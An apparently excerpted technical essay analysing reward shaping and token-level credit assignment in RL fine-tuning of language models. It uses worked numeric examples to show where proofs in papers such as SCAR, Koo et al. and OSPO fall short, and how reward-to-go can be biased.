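Suppose a developer wants to discourage very short answers early in training and sets the potential Φ to 0.01 times the number of tokens so far. A 10-token response that scores 1.0 then earns 1.1 in total, and a 200-token response that scores 0.5 earns 2.5. The worse response now earns more, even though the shaping has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step.

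Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem, and his solution is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. In the example, the last token of the long response then costs 1.99, which is the potential of the prefix before it, and the total returns to 0.5. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the rule in these terms: each transition takes back the potential that the previous one paid out, but after the last transition nothing follows to take it back. (Any fixed number would do as well as zero, since it would shift all totals equally.)

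The Bellman proof requires the potential Φ to be zero where an episode ends, which is easy to miss. No reward remains after the end, so the action value there is zero with or without shaping. But the proof gives the shaped value as Q\* − Φ, which is then zero only if Φ is. The 1999 theorem is correct as long as episodes go on forever or end in a state with zero potential. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the problem arises from the common practice of cutting experience into finite episodes that can stop anywhere. That paper still deliberately keeps non-zero terminal potentials, accepting a temporary bias for faster learning and relying on the rest of its procedure to recover the optimum. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the bias arises because an agent's actions influence where its episode ends, so the leftover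 term depends on those actions.

Even RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al.) is imprecise here. It presents shaping as a special case of redistribution and offers two ways to handle potentials that aren't zero in the first and last states. Adding a new first state and a new last state works. The other way is to subtract a "constant" from Φ.

( Φ(first) − γᵀ Φ(last) ) / ( 1 − γᵀ ),

where T is the length of the episode. This depends on the last state, so it is a different number for different episodes. For γ = 1, the usual choice for text, it also divides by zero.

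### When a redistribution is a form of shaping

For text, the two theorems coincide if each token's credit is prefix-determined, meaning that it is fixed once the policy has written the token. Let cₜ be the credit of token t in a response of T tokens, and suppose that the credits sum to the score R. The original rewards are 0 for every token except the last, which earns R. Define

- Φ(prompt) = 0,
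- Φ(unfinished prefix) = c₁ + … + cₜ, the credit paid so far,
- Φ(finished response) = 0.

Shaping with Φ turns the original rewards into the credits. At every token before the last, Φ changes by cₜ, so the reward goes from 0 to cₜ. At the last token, Φ changes by −(c₁ + … + c_{T−1}), which equals c_T − R because the credits sum to R, so the reward goes from R to c_T.

The derivation needs Φ to be a function of the state. It is one here because only one path leads to each prefix and because every credit along that path is already fixed. The equality of totals comes in only at the last token. (If the totals are R + c(x), the same construction works with Φ lower by c(x) at the prompt and at every unfinished prefix.)

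One way to get prefix-determined credits is to score each prefix and use each increase in score as the credit. Suppose the reward model gives the unfinished texts "I" and "I like" scores of 0.3 and 0.9, the same as their masked versions in the toy example.

| Token | Original reward | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| like | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
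| apples | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.2 |

An implementation would have to score the prefix alone. If it scored "I" followed by one mask per missing word, the number of masks would reveal the length of the finished response, and the credit for "I" could depend on that length.

In this setting, shaping lets a learner compare next tokens by the rewards still to come, which equal totals alone do not guarantee. Suppose the policy could also have written "I like pears", which scores 1.5. After "I like", the remaining reward is 1.2 for "apples" and 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 for "pears". The difference is 0.6, the same as between the full scores. This holds at every prefix because shaping subtracts the same Φ from the score of every continuation.

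### The proof for SCAR

Cao and colleagues begin their appendix on optimality with the shaping theorem. To apply it, they say, they must show that their reward differs from the original by a change in potential. They distribute a fraction α of the score as Shapley credits, so compared with the original reward, each step gains α times its credit, and the last step also loses α times the score. The KL terms are the same in both rewards and cancel.

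At this point a shaping proof would have to name a potential, and the appendix never does. Instead it adds up the differences over a complete response. The Shapley credits sum to the score, so the differences sum to zero, and every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. That is the equal-totals theorem, and the proof is valid for any α between 0 and 1. (The earlier caveat about the base value still applies.)

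So the theorem is right, although the paper's conclusion attributes it to potential-based shaping. In general, no potential on prefixes can produce Shapley credits, because they depend on the whole response. In the toy example, if "pears" alone scores 0.2, "I" with "pears" 0.9, "like" with "pears" 0.7, and the full text 1.5, then the Shapley values are 0.55 for "I", 0.55 for "like" and 0.40 for "pears". In "I like apples", the first two words had credits of 0.317 and 0.617. The total credit for "I like" is thus 0.933 if "apples" follows and 1.10 if "pears" does, so it isn't a function of the prefix alone.

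The name could still apply if Φ were allowed to depend on the finished response as well as the prefix. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalises shaping to potentials over an arbitrary set of variables. The telescoping sum still holds, since it only requires each step to subtract what the previous one added. But the Bellman proof fails, because a potential that depends on the next word no longer lowers the value of "apples" and "pears" by the same amount.

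Calling SCAR potential-based may therefore lead readers to think that its rewards preserve comparisons between next tokens at every prefix, a conclusion the proof does not support.

### The proof by Koo and colleagues

Koo and colleagues do name a potential. Their general claim is Proposition 1, which adds that a policy optimal for the new reward is optimal for the old one. The proof defines

Φ(s) = w₂ · (φ₁ + … + φₛ),

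the running sum of the attributions up to position s, times a weight w₂. The change in Φ from one position to the next is w₂ times the attribution of the new token, as intended.

The attributions in this sum are computed from the complete text (x in the proof). The running sum after "I like" is therefore 0.933w₂ or 1.10w₂ depending on the next word, so Φ is not a function of the state and the shaping theorem doesn't apply.

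The running sum also isn't zero at the end. For SHAP it reaches w₂(R − φ₀), where φ₀ is the base value, so adding the shaping terms to the original reward gives a total of

R + w₂(R − φ₀) = (1 + w₂)R − w₂φ₀.

For "I like apples", with a base value of 0 and w₂ = 0.8, the new total is 3.78 instead of 2.1. If φ₀ is the same for all responses to a prompt, the ranking of policies doesn't change, because the new total is a positive multiple of the old one plus a constant. But the paper's objective includes a KL penalty, and with β fixed, multiplying the scores by 1.8 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 1.8.

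The proof states that the attributions sum approximately to the reward, but it doesn't account for the error, which can be large for LIME. The ten-token answer from the discussion of LIME scores 1, but its credits sum to about 0.02. Suppose a competing answer scores 0.9 and its credits sum to 0.9. With w₂ = 0.8, the totals are about 1.02 and 1.62, so the optimal policy for the new reward gives the worse answer. This is a counterexample to the proposition as stated, which covers all additive attribution methods.

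Setting Φ to zero for finished responses fixes most of this. The shaping terms then sum to zero whether the attributions come from SHAP, LIME or are arbitrary numbers, so the optimal policies stay the same by the equal-totals theorem. The resulting reward still isn't potential-based in the sense of Ng, Harada and Russell, because Φ still depends on later words.

The experiments by Koo and colleagues avoid the problem if they give the original share once per response. The softmax-weighted rewards described earlier then have equal totals, which preserve the optimal policy for a reason unrelated to their proof.

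### What is lost with the Markov property

Credits that depend on later tokens preserve the ranking of policies by full return, but they don't fit the Bellman equation. Suppose a policy always begins with "I like" and then writes "apples" with probability p and "pears" otherwise. The average Shapley credit for "I" is 0.55 − 0.233p, so it depends on how the policy chooses the later word. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the expected reward R for writing "I" after the prompt would be the same whatever the policy did afterwards. The Bellman equation for Q\* relies on this, because it holds R fixed while maximizing over later actions.

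For a fixed policy, one can still average each token's credit over the continuations that the policy would write and treat the averages as ordinary rewards. In text the state contains the whole history, so the resulting values satisfy a Bellman equation for that policy. But the averages become outdated as soon as the policy changes, which happens after every training update.

Theorem A3 in RUDDER states that redistributions that leave zero expected future reward after every action generally violate the Markov property, so that the Bellman equation fails. The proof doesn't cover text, because it constructs a process with at least as many state-action pairs at one step as at the next, whereas in text the number of prefixes multiplies with every token. Crediting each token with the change in the expected final score under a given policy leaves zero expected future reward, and that change depends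 only on the prefix and the token. So redistributing the reward of a response preserves the Markov property unless the credits depend on later tokens.

Rewards that preserve the optimal policy can still be hard to learn from. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) delayed each reward by k steps and gave any remaining rewards at the end of the episode, so the totals stayed equal. In one task, the agent saw a random number at each of 256 steps and earned 1 point for naming which of eight intervals contained it. The best policy needs no memory, with or without the delay. Agents trained with PPO still did worse as the delay grew, and networks with memory did no better than those without. In a pole-balancing task, however, performance did not decline steadily with the delay.

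If two rewards give every policy the same expected return up to a constant, the gradients of those returns with respect to the model's parameters are also the same. The REINFORCE update given earlier uses only the total reward, so replacing the score with credits that have the same total preserves the optimal policy but doesn't change any update.

To learn faster from credits, an algorithm has to use them separately, for instance by reinforcing each token only with the rewards from that token onward. If the credits are prefix-determined, leaving out the earlier rewards doesn't change the average update, because those rewards depend only on the prefix and so are the same for every possible next token. But if the credits depend on later tokens, the omitted rewards can depend on the choice the algorithm is trying to evaluate, and equal totals no longer guarantee that the average update is right.

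## Credit that depends on later tokens

To reduce noise, PPO and most other policy-gradient methods multiply each token's update by the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onward, instead of the full return. When credits depend on the whole response, this substitution can reverse the average update, even if each response's credits add up to its score.

### Why past rewards usually drop out

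The gradient with the full return comes first. For one prompt x, the objective is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · G(y),

where G(y) is the return of response y. Differentiating a probability gives ∇π = π · ∇ log π, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. So

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | prefix) · G(y) ].

Only the total G(y) appears, so the formula holds for any division of G(y) into token rewards r₁, …, r_T.

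The reward-to-go version replaces G(y) by rₜ + … + r_T. It therefore leaves out

E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | prefix) · (r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) ],

and its average is right only if this term is zero. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, spells out the proof that introductory courses tend to skip. Fix everything before token t. If the earlier rewards are now constants, they can move outside the average over yₜ, where they multiply

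Σ π(yₜ | prefix) · ∇ log π(yₜ | prefix) = ∇ Σ π(yₜ | prefix) = ∇ 1 = 0,

with both sums running over all possible next tokens.

The substitution requires earlier rewards to be fixed before the later action is chosen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it the causality trick and justifies it by the fact that an action cannot influence rewards that occurred before it. In a video game, for example, a later move can't change the points earned by an earlier one. But an attribution method calculates its credits after the last token, so the choice at step 2 can change the credit for token 1, even though that credit counts as a reward at step 1.

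Siboni's second derivation shows the same requirement. It expresses the expected value of each reward as an average over prefixes that end where the reward arrives. Such a prefix contains no later choices, so reward-to-go follows directly, with no terms to cancel. With whole-response credit, this derivation fails at its first line because the credit isn't a function of the prefix.

Other proofs impose the condition in different forms. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) requires the sum of past rewards to depend only on the states visited so far. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops past rewards because they are fixed given the context. This is true in its setting, where a student model writes text and a teacher model's probabilities supply the reward for each token, because that reward depends only on the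 prefix and the token. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes causality, meaning that a reward depends on the past and not on the future, and its gradient for PPO relies on this assumption.

The condition still allows earlier credits to vary, as long as their average is the same for every possible next token. Random sampling error in Shapley values is therefore harmless here too. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' definition of a causal redistribution allows for such noise. It requires the expected reward at a step, given the whole episode, to equal the expected reward given only the episode up to that step. Any redistribution that meets this definition can safely use reward-to-go.

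### A two-token counterexample

The following example was made up for illustration. A response has two tokens. The first is always a, and the second is b or c. The reward model gives these scores to the masked and complete texts:

| Visible tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 0.4 |
| b | 0 |
| c | 0.6 |
| a, b | 1.0 |
| a, c | 0.8 |

Token b adds no reward by itself but adds a lot after token a, as "bad" does after "not" in a favourable review. Token c adds reward by itself and adds less after token a.

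With two tokens there are two orders, so each Shapley value is an average of two increments:

- In ab, a gets (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7 and b gets (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3.
- In ac, a gets (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3 and c gets (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5.

The credits add up to 1.0 and 0.8, so the totals are exact and the optimal policy always writes b. At the second token, however, the reward-to-go is 0.3 for b and 0.5 for c.

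Suppose the policy writes b with probability p and has one parameter θ, the log-odds of b. The average update to θ is then p(1 − p) times the difference between the returns for b and c. With the full return it is +0.2 · p(1 − p), and with reward-to-go it is −0.2 · p(1 − p). A policy that starts at p = 0.5 has an expected score of 0.9, and training with reward-to-go lowers it towards 0.8. Larger batches only make the decline smoother.

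The missing part is the credit of a, which is 0.7 before b and 0.3 before c. Shapley values split the effect of an interaction between two tokens equally between them. The combination ab scores 0.6 more than the sum of its parts, so a and b each receive 0.3 of the gain. The combination ac scores 0.8 instead of 1.0, so a and c each lose 0.1. When the policy chooses b or c, reward-to-go excludes the share assigned to a, because a came earlier.

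An earlier token's Shapley credit also changes whenever the choice of a later token changes how the two interact. If the score were a sum of token values, the prefix would determine each credit, but there would then be little need for Shapley values.

Learning the wrong token late in a response can also lead the policy to learn the wrong earlier token. Suppose the policy could start with another token, d, which always leads to a score of 0.9. The update for the first token uses the full return, since no reward comes before it. Once the policy has learned to write c after a, starting with a yields only 0.8, so the policy learns to start with d. It then scores 0.9, while the best response scores 1.0. This happens even though the first token's update was correct throughout, given how the policy chose later tokens.

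### The same error in PPO

PPO trains a critic, an additional network that predicts the return from each prefix. A token's advantage is roughly the reward-to-go minus the critic's prediction for the prefix before the token. If b and c are equally likely, an accurate critic predicts 0.4 after a, the average of 0.3 and 0.5. The advantage is then −0.1 for b and +0.1 for c, so PPO makes b less likely.

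The critic predicts the wrong quantity exactly, so a more accurate critic would not help. Its prediction is also the same for b and c, so subtracting it can't restore a difference between them. PPO implementations usually combine sampled rewards with the critic's later predictions, and a parameter λ sets the mix. With an exact critic, λ has no effect on the average advantage, so changing it doesn't remove the bias either.

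Averaging each credit over the policy's continuations, as described earlier, doesn't repair this. The average credit of a is 0.3 + 0.4p, so the totals become 0.6 + 0.4p for ab and 0.8 + 0.4p for ac. The worse response earns more for every p. Averaging preserves the expected return of the current policy, 0.8 + 0.2p, and still gets the comparison between its choices wrong. (The counterfactual method of Li, Lee and Bareinboim also averages credits over episodes, but its credits are of a different kind, so this example doesn't refute their theorem.)

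Cao et al. and Koo et al. both use PPO to train on credits that depend on the whole response. The equal-totals theorem and the proof for SCAR cover only the objective, not an update that uses just part of each total.

Koo and colleagues first pass the attributions through a softmax, which turns 0.7 and 0.3 into shares of 0.60 and 0.40, and 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.45 and 0.55. Multiplying these shares by the scores gives b a reward of 0.40 and c a reward of 0.44. The margin is smaller than without the softmax, but PPO would still favour c if the reward consisted only of these credits. If the rest of the reward is the original score, given once at the end, b has the higher reward as long as the softmax credits make up less than about 84% of the mixture.

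Researchers noticed non-causal rewards well before anyone applied SHAP to reward models. Look-ahead advice is reward shaping with a potential that depends on the action as well as the state, so the shaping reward at step t includes the potential of the action at step t + 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this redistribution non-causal and warn that a learner cannot use it directly to choose the best action at time t. An action's potential is added to the reward one step before the action and subtracted at the action's own step. The reward-to-go from that action includes only the subtraction, so an action with a high potential looks worse than it is unless the learner adds the potential back.

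They also consider integrated gradients as a way to redistribute rewards and prefer another method, partly because integrated gradients use information from later in the episode. The drawbacks they mention are a reward that may not be Markov and high variance. For a learner that uses reward-to-go there is a bias as well. Their remark that even non-optimal redistributions "ensure correct learning" is therefore too strong. The Shapley credits in the two-token example meet their definition of a redistribution, and PPO learns the wrong response from them. (Their own experiments use a causal method, so the mistake doesn't affect them.)

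### Mixing in the final score

Cao and colleagues pay a fraction α of the score as Shapley credits and the rest at the last token. The reward-to-go at any token is then

score − α · (credits of earlier tokens),

leaving aside the KL penalty. The final payment is always still to come, so only the Shapley part can go missing. For the two-token example this gives 1.0 − 0.7α for b and 0.8 − 0.3α for c:

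| α | b | c | Preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | b |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | neither |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | c |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | c |

So b wins only if α is below 0.5. Cao and colleagues used 0.8 or 1.0, depending on the task.

The threshold for α is the difference between the two continuations' scores divided by the difference between their earlier credits, which in this example is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the better continuation doesn't raise the earlier credits, any α is safe. If two continuations have nearly the same score but very different earlier credits, even a small α can reverse the preference.

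A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the direction it moves in. Each token's KL penalty depends only on the prefix and the token, so dropping the earlier KL penalties is harmless. Suppose the reference policy writes b and c equally often. With β = 0.2 and α = 0.8, as in two of the tasks, the true optimum writes b 73% of the time, while training with reward-to-go settles at 35%. With the summarisation settings, β = 0.05 and α = 1.0, the figures are 98% and 2%.

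The bias also depends on how Cao and colleagues group tokens, because they assign the Shapley value of each phrase or sentence to its last token. Every token in the first unit therefore has the full return ahead of it, and the bias begins only with the second unit. Treating the whole response as one unit would remove the bias, but the reward would no longer be dense. A smaller problem with phrases is that they come from a grammatical parse of the finished response, so a later word can change where an earlier phrase ends and therefore when its credit arrives.

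None of this shows how often PPO with Shapley credits prefers the wrong token in practice. A developer could measure this by sampling several continuations from the same prefix and comparing the total credit the prefix receives under each. If the totals hardly differ, reward-to-go is nearly unbiased at that prefix. If the totals differ by more than the scores do, the ranking of the continuations may be wrong.

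### Equal credit and response length

The problem doesn't require Shapley values or interactions between words. Cao and colleagues include a baseline that divides the score equally among all tokens. In a response of T tokens with score R, the reward-to-go at token t is

R · (T − t + 1) / T.

If all responses have the same length, this is a positive multiple of the score. In a four-token response, the multiples are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The better continuation at each prefix therefore still has more remaining reward, so the optimal policy is unchanged if the policy can choose separately at every prefix.

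That conclusion assumes no KL penalty. With one, equal credit gives late tokens a much weaker incentive relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose a response has 53 tokens, β = 0.05, and the two choices for the last token lead to scores that differ by 1. If the reward is the score itself and the reference policy gives both choices equal probability, the odds in favour of the better token are e²⁰ to 1, or nearly 500 million to 1. With equal credit, the reward difference at the last token is 1/53, and the odds are about 1.5 to 1.

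When length varies, equal credit can reverse a preference even without a penalty. Suppose the policy has written one token and can either stop or continue, and the end marker counts as a token.

| Choice at the second token | Length | Score | Credit per token | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Continue | 4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.675 |

The longer response has a lower score, but three of its four credits are still to come when the policy chooses whether to continue. Continuing reduces the first token's credit from 0.5 to 0.225, but reward-to-go leaves out this loss because it only counts credits from the current token onward.

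The effect can be large. The instruction task of Cao and colleagues allows responses of 8 to 256 tokens. If a response stops at token 8 with a score of 1.0, the reward remaining from that token onward is 0.125. If it continues to token 256, 249/256 of the final score remains, so at token 8 a 256-token response looks better even if it scores only 0.13.

Negative scores reverse the bias towards long responses. If both responses in the table scored −1, the reward-to-go would be −0.5 for stopping and −0.75 for continuing, which would favour the shorter response. The zero point of a reward model is often arbitrary, yet adding a constant to all scores could turn a bias towards long responses into a bias towards short ones. With the full return, the constant would not change which response is favoured.

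Credits based on attention or softmax weights have a similar weakness. The weights have a fixed total, so a new token can reduce the shares of earlier tokens. Suppose one continuation leads to a score of 1.0, with 50% of the weight on tokens not yet written, and another leads to a score of 0.9, with 80% on tokens not yet written. Their rewards-to-go are 0.5 and 0.72, so the lower-scoring continuation is favored. A policy can therefore increase its reward-to-go by writing words that receive large weights, whether or not they improve the response.

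The bias shrinks if most of the weight always falls near the end, for instance on the closing punctuation, because little reward then comes early enough to be left out. But such credits are close to a single final reward.

### Keeping the full return

The simplest repair is to multiply every token's update by the full return. This is unbiased for any division of the score, but it loses the noise reduction of reward-to-go. In the earlier example of 100 independent tokens worth +1 or −1 each, the full return exposes every token's update to noise from the other 99. Reward-to-go exposes token t's update only to noise from the 100 − t tokens after it, an average of 49.5, which halves the variance of that noise.

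A more basic objection to whole-response credits is that, as with REINFORCE earlier, they don't change any update if they add up to the final score and PPO keeps the full return. The critic then learns to predict the final score, and PPO subtracts that prediction from the score, just as ordinary PPO does with one reward at the end. The developer therefore gains nothing from the many extra calls to the reward model.

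### Paying for changes in the score

The other repair is to reward each token with its prefix difference, the increase in score when that token is added to the prefix. These differences are prefix-determined. In the two-token example, a gets 0.4 whatever comes next, b gets 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and c gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Reward-to-go is now 0.2 higher for b than for c, the same as the difference between the full scores.

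Prefix differences are closely related to Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a token's increments over all orders in which the tokens could be added, while prefix differences use only the order in which the policy wrote them. In any other order, at least one token is added after a token that follows it in the text, so its increment can depend on a later choice. Writing order is therefore the only order that guarantees prefix-determined credits. It gives the later token the whole effect of an interaction. This is unsatisfactory for dividing credit fairly between "not" and "bad", but it is what a learner needs when it has already written "not" and is choosing the next word.

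We can also get the same numbers by keeping the Shapley values and rewarding each change in credit at the step where it occurs. After the first token, a has a credit of 0.4. Adding b raises a's credit to 0.7 and gives b 0.3, so the total rises by 0.6. Adding c instead lowers a's credit to 0.3 and gives c 0.5, so the total rises by 0.4. The second token therefore receives a reward of 0.6 or 0.4, exactly the prefix differences. PPO with ordinary Shapley credits goes wrong because it counts the change in a's credit at step 1 instead of step 2.

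The drawback is that the reward model must score unfinished text. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, objects that partial sequences lie outside reward models' training data, so their scores are often inaccurate. Zhang, who also worked on SCAR, proposes Shapley credits for the finished response as the solution. But computing these credits also requires scoring partial text, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. SCAR fills the gaps in that text with spaces, so an unbroken prefix is probably closer to normal text.

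Inaccurate prefix scores can make learning slow or noisy, but they don't change the comparison between next tokens. Suppose the reward model gave an absurd score of 5 to the prefix a. Then b would earn −4.0 and c would earn −4.2, so b would still be ahead by 0.2. The error cancels because these credits are a form of potential-based shaping.

Unfinished text sometimes has no useful score. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematical problem would give every incomplete prefix 0, so the last token would receive the entire reward. These credits would be correct but no denser than the original reward.

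RUDDER avoids this difficulty by predicting the final return at every step instead of scoring the unfinished episode as if it were complete. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM on finished episodes to make this prediction, and each action receives the change in it as credit. If b and c are equally likely in the two-token example, the correct prediction after a is 0.9, so b receives +0.1 and c receives −0.1.

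| Credits | a before b | a before c | b | c | Reward-to-go favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | c |
| Prefix scores | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | b |
| Predicted returns, from a start of 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | b |

Accurate return predictions have a further advantage. After action a, the remaining rewards average zero, so each action's effect shows up immediately and later rewards add less noise. But accuracy is hard to achieve, and if the prediction changes when the true expectation hasn't, the agent receives a spurious reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly because its consecutive predictions rely on the same stored information, so their errors tend to be similar and to cancel in the difference. The errors of a network that makes a fresh prediction from each state are less likely to cancel.

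Prediction errors also leave a gap between the sum of the credits and the true return. RUDDER adds this remainder as an extra reward after the last step. This preserves the optimal policy because a reward at the end is part of the reward-to-go at every step. Spreading the remainder over the episode would make early credits depend on later actions again.

For language models, sampling fresh continuations as VinePPO does would supply such predictions, but it would take a lot of compute. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It divides the chain into segments and generates no additional text. After each segment, it measures the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer and to a reference solution that leads to that answer. A segment's credit is the resulting change in these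 probabilities. The method uses segments because scoring every token would take thousands of evaluations per response.

The estimate counts only the reference solutions, so it underestimates the value of a chain of thought leading to a different correct solution. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that this bias is usually tolerable because differences between neighbouring estimates can still point in the right direction. They concede that the differences could be meaningless for problems with several very different solutions. As with inaccurate prefix scores, these errors would not change the optimum if the learner received the raw differences plus any remainder at the end.

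But the algorithm's last step normalises the credits over the whole chain, which can make a segment's credit depend on later text again. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.2 in the first segment. One continuation then adds 0.6 and another adds 0.2, and both end in a correct answer with a reward of 1. If normalising means rescaling the credits to sum to 1, the second segment gets 0.75 in the first continuation and 0.5 in the second. Training on these credits with reward-to-go would favour the first continuation, although the two are equally good. If the uncredited part of the reward (0.2 and 0.6, respectively) were added at the end instead, both continuations would have a reward-to-go of 0.8.

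## Training each token, component or agent on its own share

Reward-to-go leaves out the credits of earlier tokens. Some methods leave out those of later tokens as well, so that each token's update uses only the credit assigned to that token. This own-share update moves the parameters in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | prefix) · cₜ,

where cₜ is the credit of token t. Equal totals preserve the optimum for a learner that maximises the total, and an own-share update never computes the total. The same problem arises when each component of a reward has its own learner, or when each agent in a team maximises its own part of a common score.

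### Why prefix differences fail

Rewarding each token with the increase it produces in the prefix's score preserves the optimal policy if the token is trained on its reward-to-go, but may not if it is trained only on its own share. In this made-up example, a response starts with a or d, the second token is always b, and the empty prefix scores 0.

| Response | Score after the first token | Final score | First token's credit | Credit of b |
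|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| db | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The credits add up to the final scores, and each one is fixed once the policy has written the token. Let p be the probability of starting with a. The average update to the log-odds of a is +0.5 · p(1 − p) with reward-to-go, but −0.5 · p(1 − p) with each token's own share. Training on own shares therefore teaches the policy to write db, which gets half the achievable score.

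The 1.2 that b earns after a can't correct this, because it could only make b more likely after a, where b is already certain. An own-share update therefore penalises any opening that lowers the score at first but leads to a higher final score, as "not" might in "not bad".

### Why the advantage is safe

The advantage of a token is the expected final score after the policy writes it, minus the expected final score before. Both expectations assume that the current policy writes the rest. The gradient of the expected score is

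∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | prefix) · A(prefix, yₜ) ],

which has the form of an own-share update. It needs no later credits because the advantage already includes a token's effect on everything that follows. So an own-share update is right on average if each token's average credit equals its advantage, give or take an amount that is the same for every possible next token.

If *a* and *d* are equally likely in the example, the expected final score at the start is 0.75. The advantage is +0.25 for *a*, −0.25 for *d* and 0 for *b*. RUDDER is designed to produce these values by crediting each action with the change in predicted return. A reward model's prefix scores would produce them only if the score of an unfinished text equalled the expected score of the finished one. Here the reward model scores the prefix *a* at −0.2, but the expected final score after *a* is 1.0.

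A credit can also be a positive multiple of the advantage, if the multiple depends only on the prefix. The update at each prefix then still goes in the right direction, but it is larger at some prefixes than at others. If the policy has separate parameters for each prefix, this affects only the speed of learning.

A language model uses the same parameters at every prefix, so multiplying the advantage by different amounts at different prefixes can reverse a parameter's update. Suppose one prefix contributes +1.0 to a parameter's gradient and another contributes −0.6, so the true gradient is +0.4. If the credits at the first prefix are only half the advantage, the sum becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the parameter moves the wrong way.

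### Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization

Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO), the method of Nath and colleagues, uses an own-share update. It starts from GRPO's advantage Â for a whole response, which is the response's score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A response of T tokens then gives token t the advantage

Aₜ = T · (share of token t) · Â,

where the share is the token's Owen value divided by the sum of the Owen values in the response. GRPO's usual update follows, with Aₜ in place of Â. No step adds up the advantages of later tokens.

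OSPO's values differ from the Owen values defined earlier because OSPO averages a segment's increments over runs of neighbouring segments, not over orders. The values therefore need not add up to the text's score. For "I like pears", with the scores used before, the averages are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.33, which add up to 1.37, but the text scores 1.5. Nath and colleagues assume that the values add up to the score, but the error does no harm here because dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 1 anyway.

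They prove that the average of the token advantages equals Â. This keeps updates for long and short responses on a similar scale, but it doesn't determine which tokens become more likely. In the appendix, they also state that the method and its rank-based variant "maintain the theoretical guarantees of potential-based reward shaping", but they don't name a potential. They incorrectly describe shaping as scaling the attributions to match the sequence's reward.

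The update can in fact reverse a correct preference. Take an invented shopping query that begins with "coats", which scores 0.6 alone. Adding "please" leaves the score at 0.6, and adding "toys" lowers it to 0.2. Either second word scores 0 alone. With only two segments, OSPO's values are ordinary Shapley values:

- In "coats please", the values are 0.6 and 0, so the shares are 1 and 0.
- In "coats toys", the values are 0.4 and −0.2, so the shares are 2 and −1.

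If half the group writes each query, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2.

| Query | Score | Â | Share of second word | Advantage of second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coats please | 0.6 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| coats toys | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The negative share and the negative Â multiply to a positive number, so the update makes "toys" more likely. The same happens in any group that contains both queries, and training lowers the expected score from 0.4 towards 0.2. Plain GRPO would give the second words advantages of +1 and −1, and would learn the better query.

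A token with a larger share receives a larger advantage only when Â is positive, although Nath and colleagues say that it always does. In a below-average response the order reverses, so the most useful token receives the largest penalty. In "coats toys", for example, "coats" gets −4.

Neither variant of OSPO fixes the example. OSPO-CLIP limits each advantage to two standard deviations, which leaves the +2 and the 0 unchanged. OSPO-RANK replaces the values with ranks, starting from 0 for the lowest. The second word ranks lowest in both queries, so its advantage is 0 either way and training does not favor "please".

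The reversal can occur only when a segment lowers the score. A developer could see how often this occurs by counting negative shares in below-average responses.

### Token rewards added to the advantage

Wu and colleagues also use each token's reward only at that token. They keep the GRPO advantage Â, calculated from whether the final answer is correct, and add a multiple of the token reward described earlier:

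Aₜ = Â + α · (R + ω · R · wₜ).

R is the process reward, which is a reward model's score for the reasoning, and wₜ is the token's weight. The weights sum to 1. By default, α is 0.1 for models that reason briefly and 1.0 for models that write long chains of thought.

Every token's reward includes a full copy of R, which made the totals wrong but helps in an own-share update. Multiplying every token's update by R is REINFORCE with the process reward as the return, so this part of the update is unbiased. If the formula gave each token only its weighted fraction of R, the totals would be proportional to R, but the updates could be wrong, as in the examples above.

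The remaining error comes from the term with wₜ. Suppose two choices for the last token lead to process rewards of 0.90 and 0.85 and give that token weights of 0.1 and 0.5. With ω = 0.6, the token rewards are 0.954 and 1.105, so the worse choice gets the higher reward. With α = 0.1, this adds only 0.015 to the difference in advantage. If half the group answers correctly, the advantages of a right and a wrong answer differ by 2, so the error matters mainly when comparing responses with the same outcome. The error also shrinks as passages get longer, since the average weight in a 100-token passage is 0.01.

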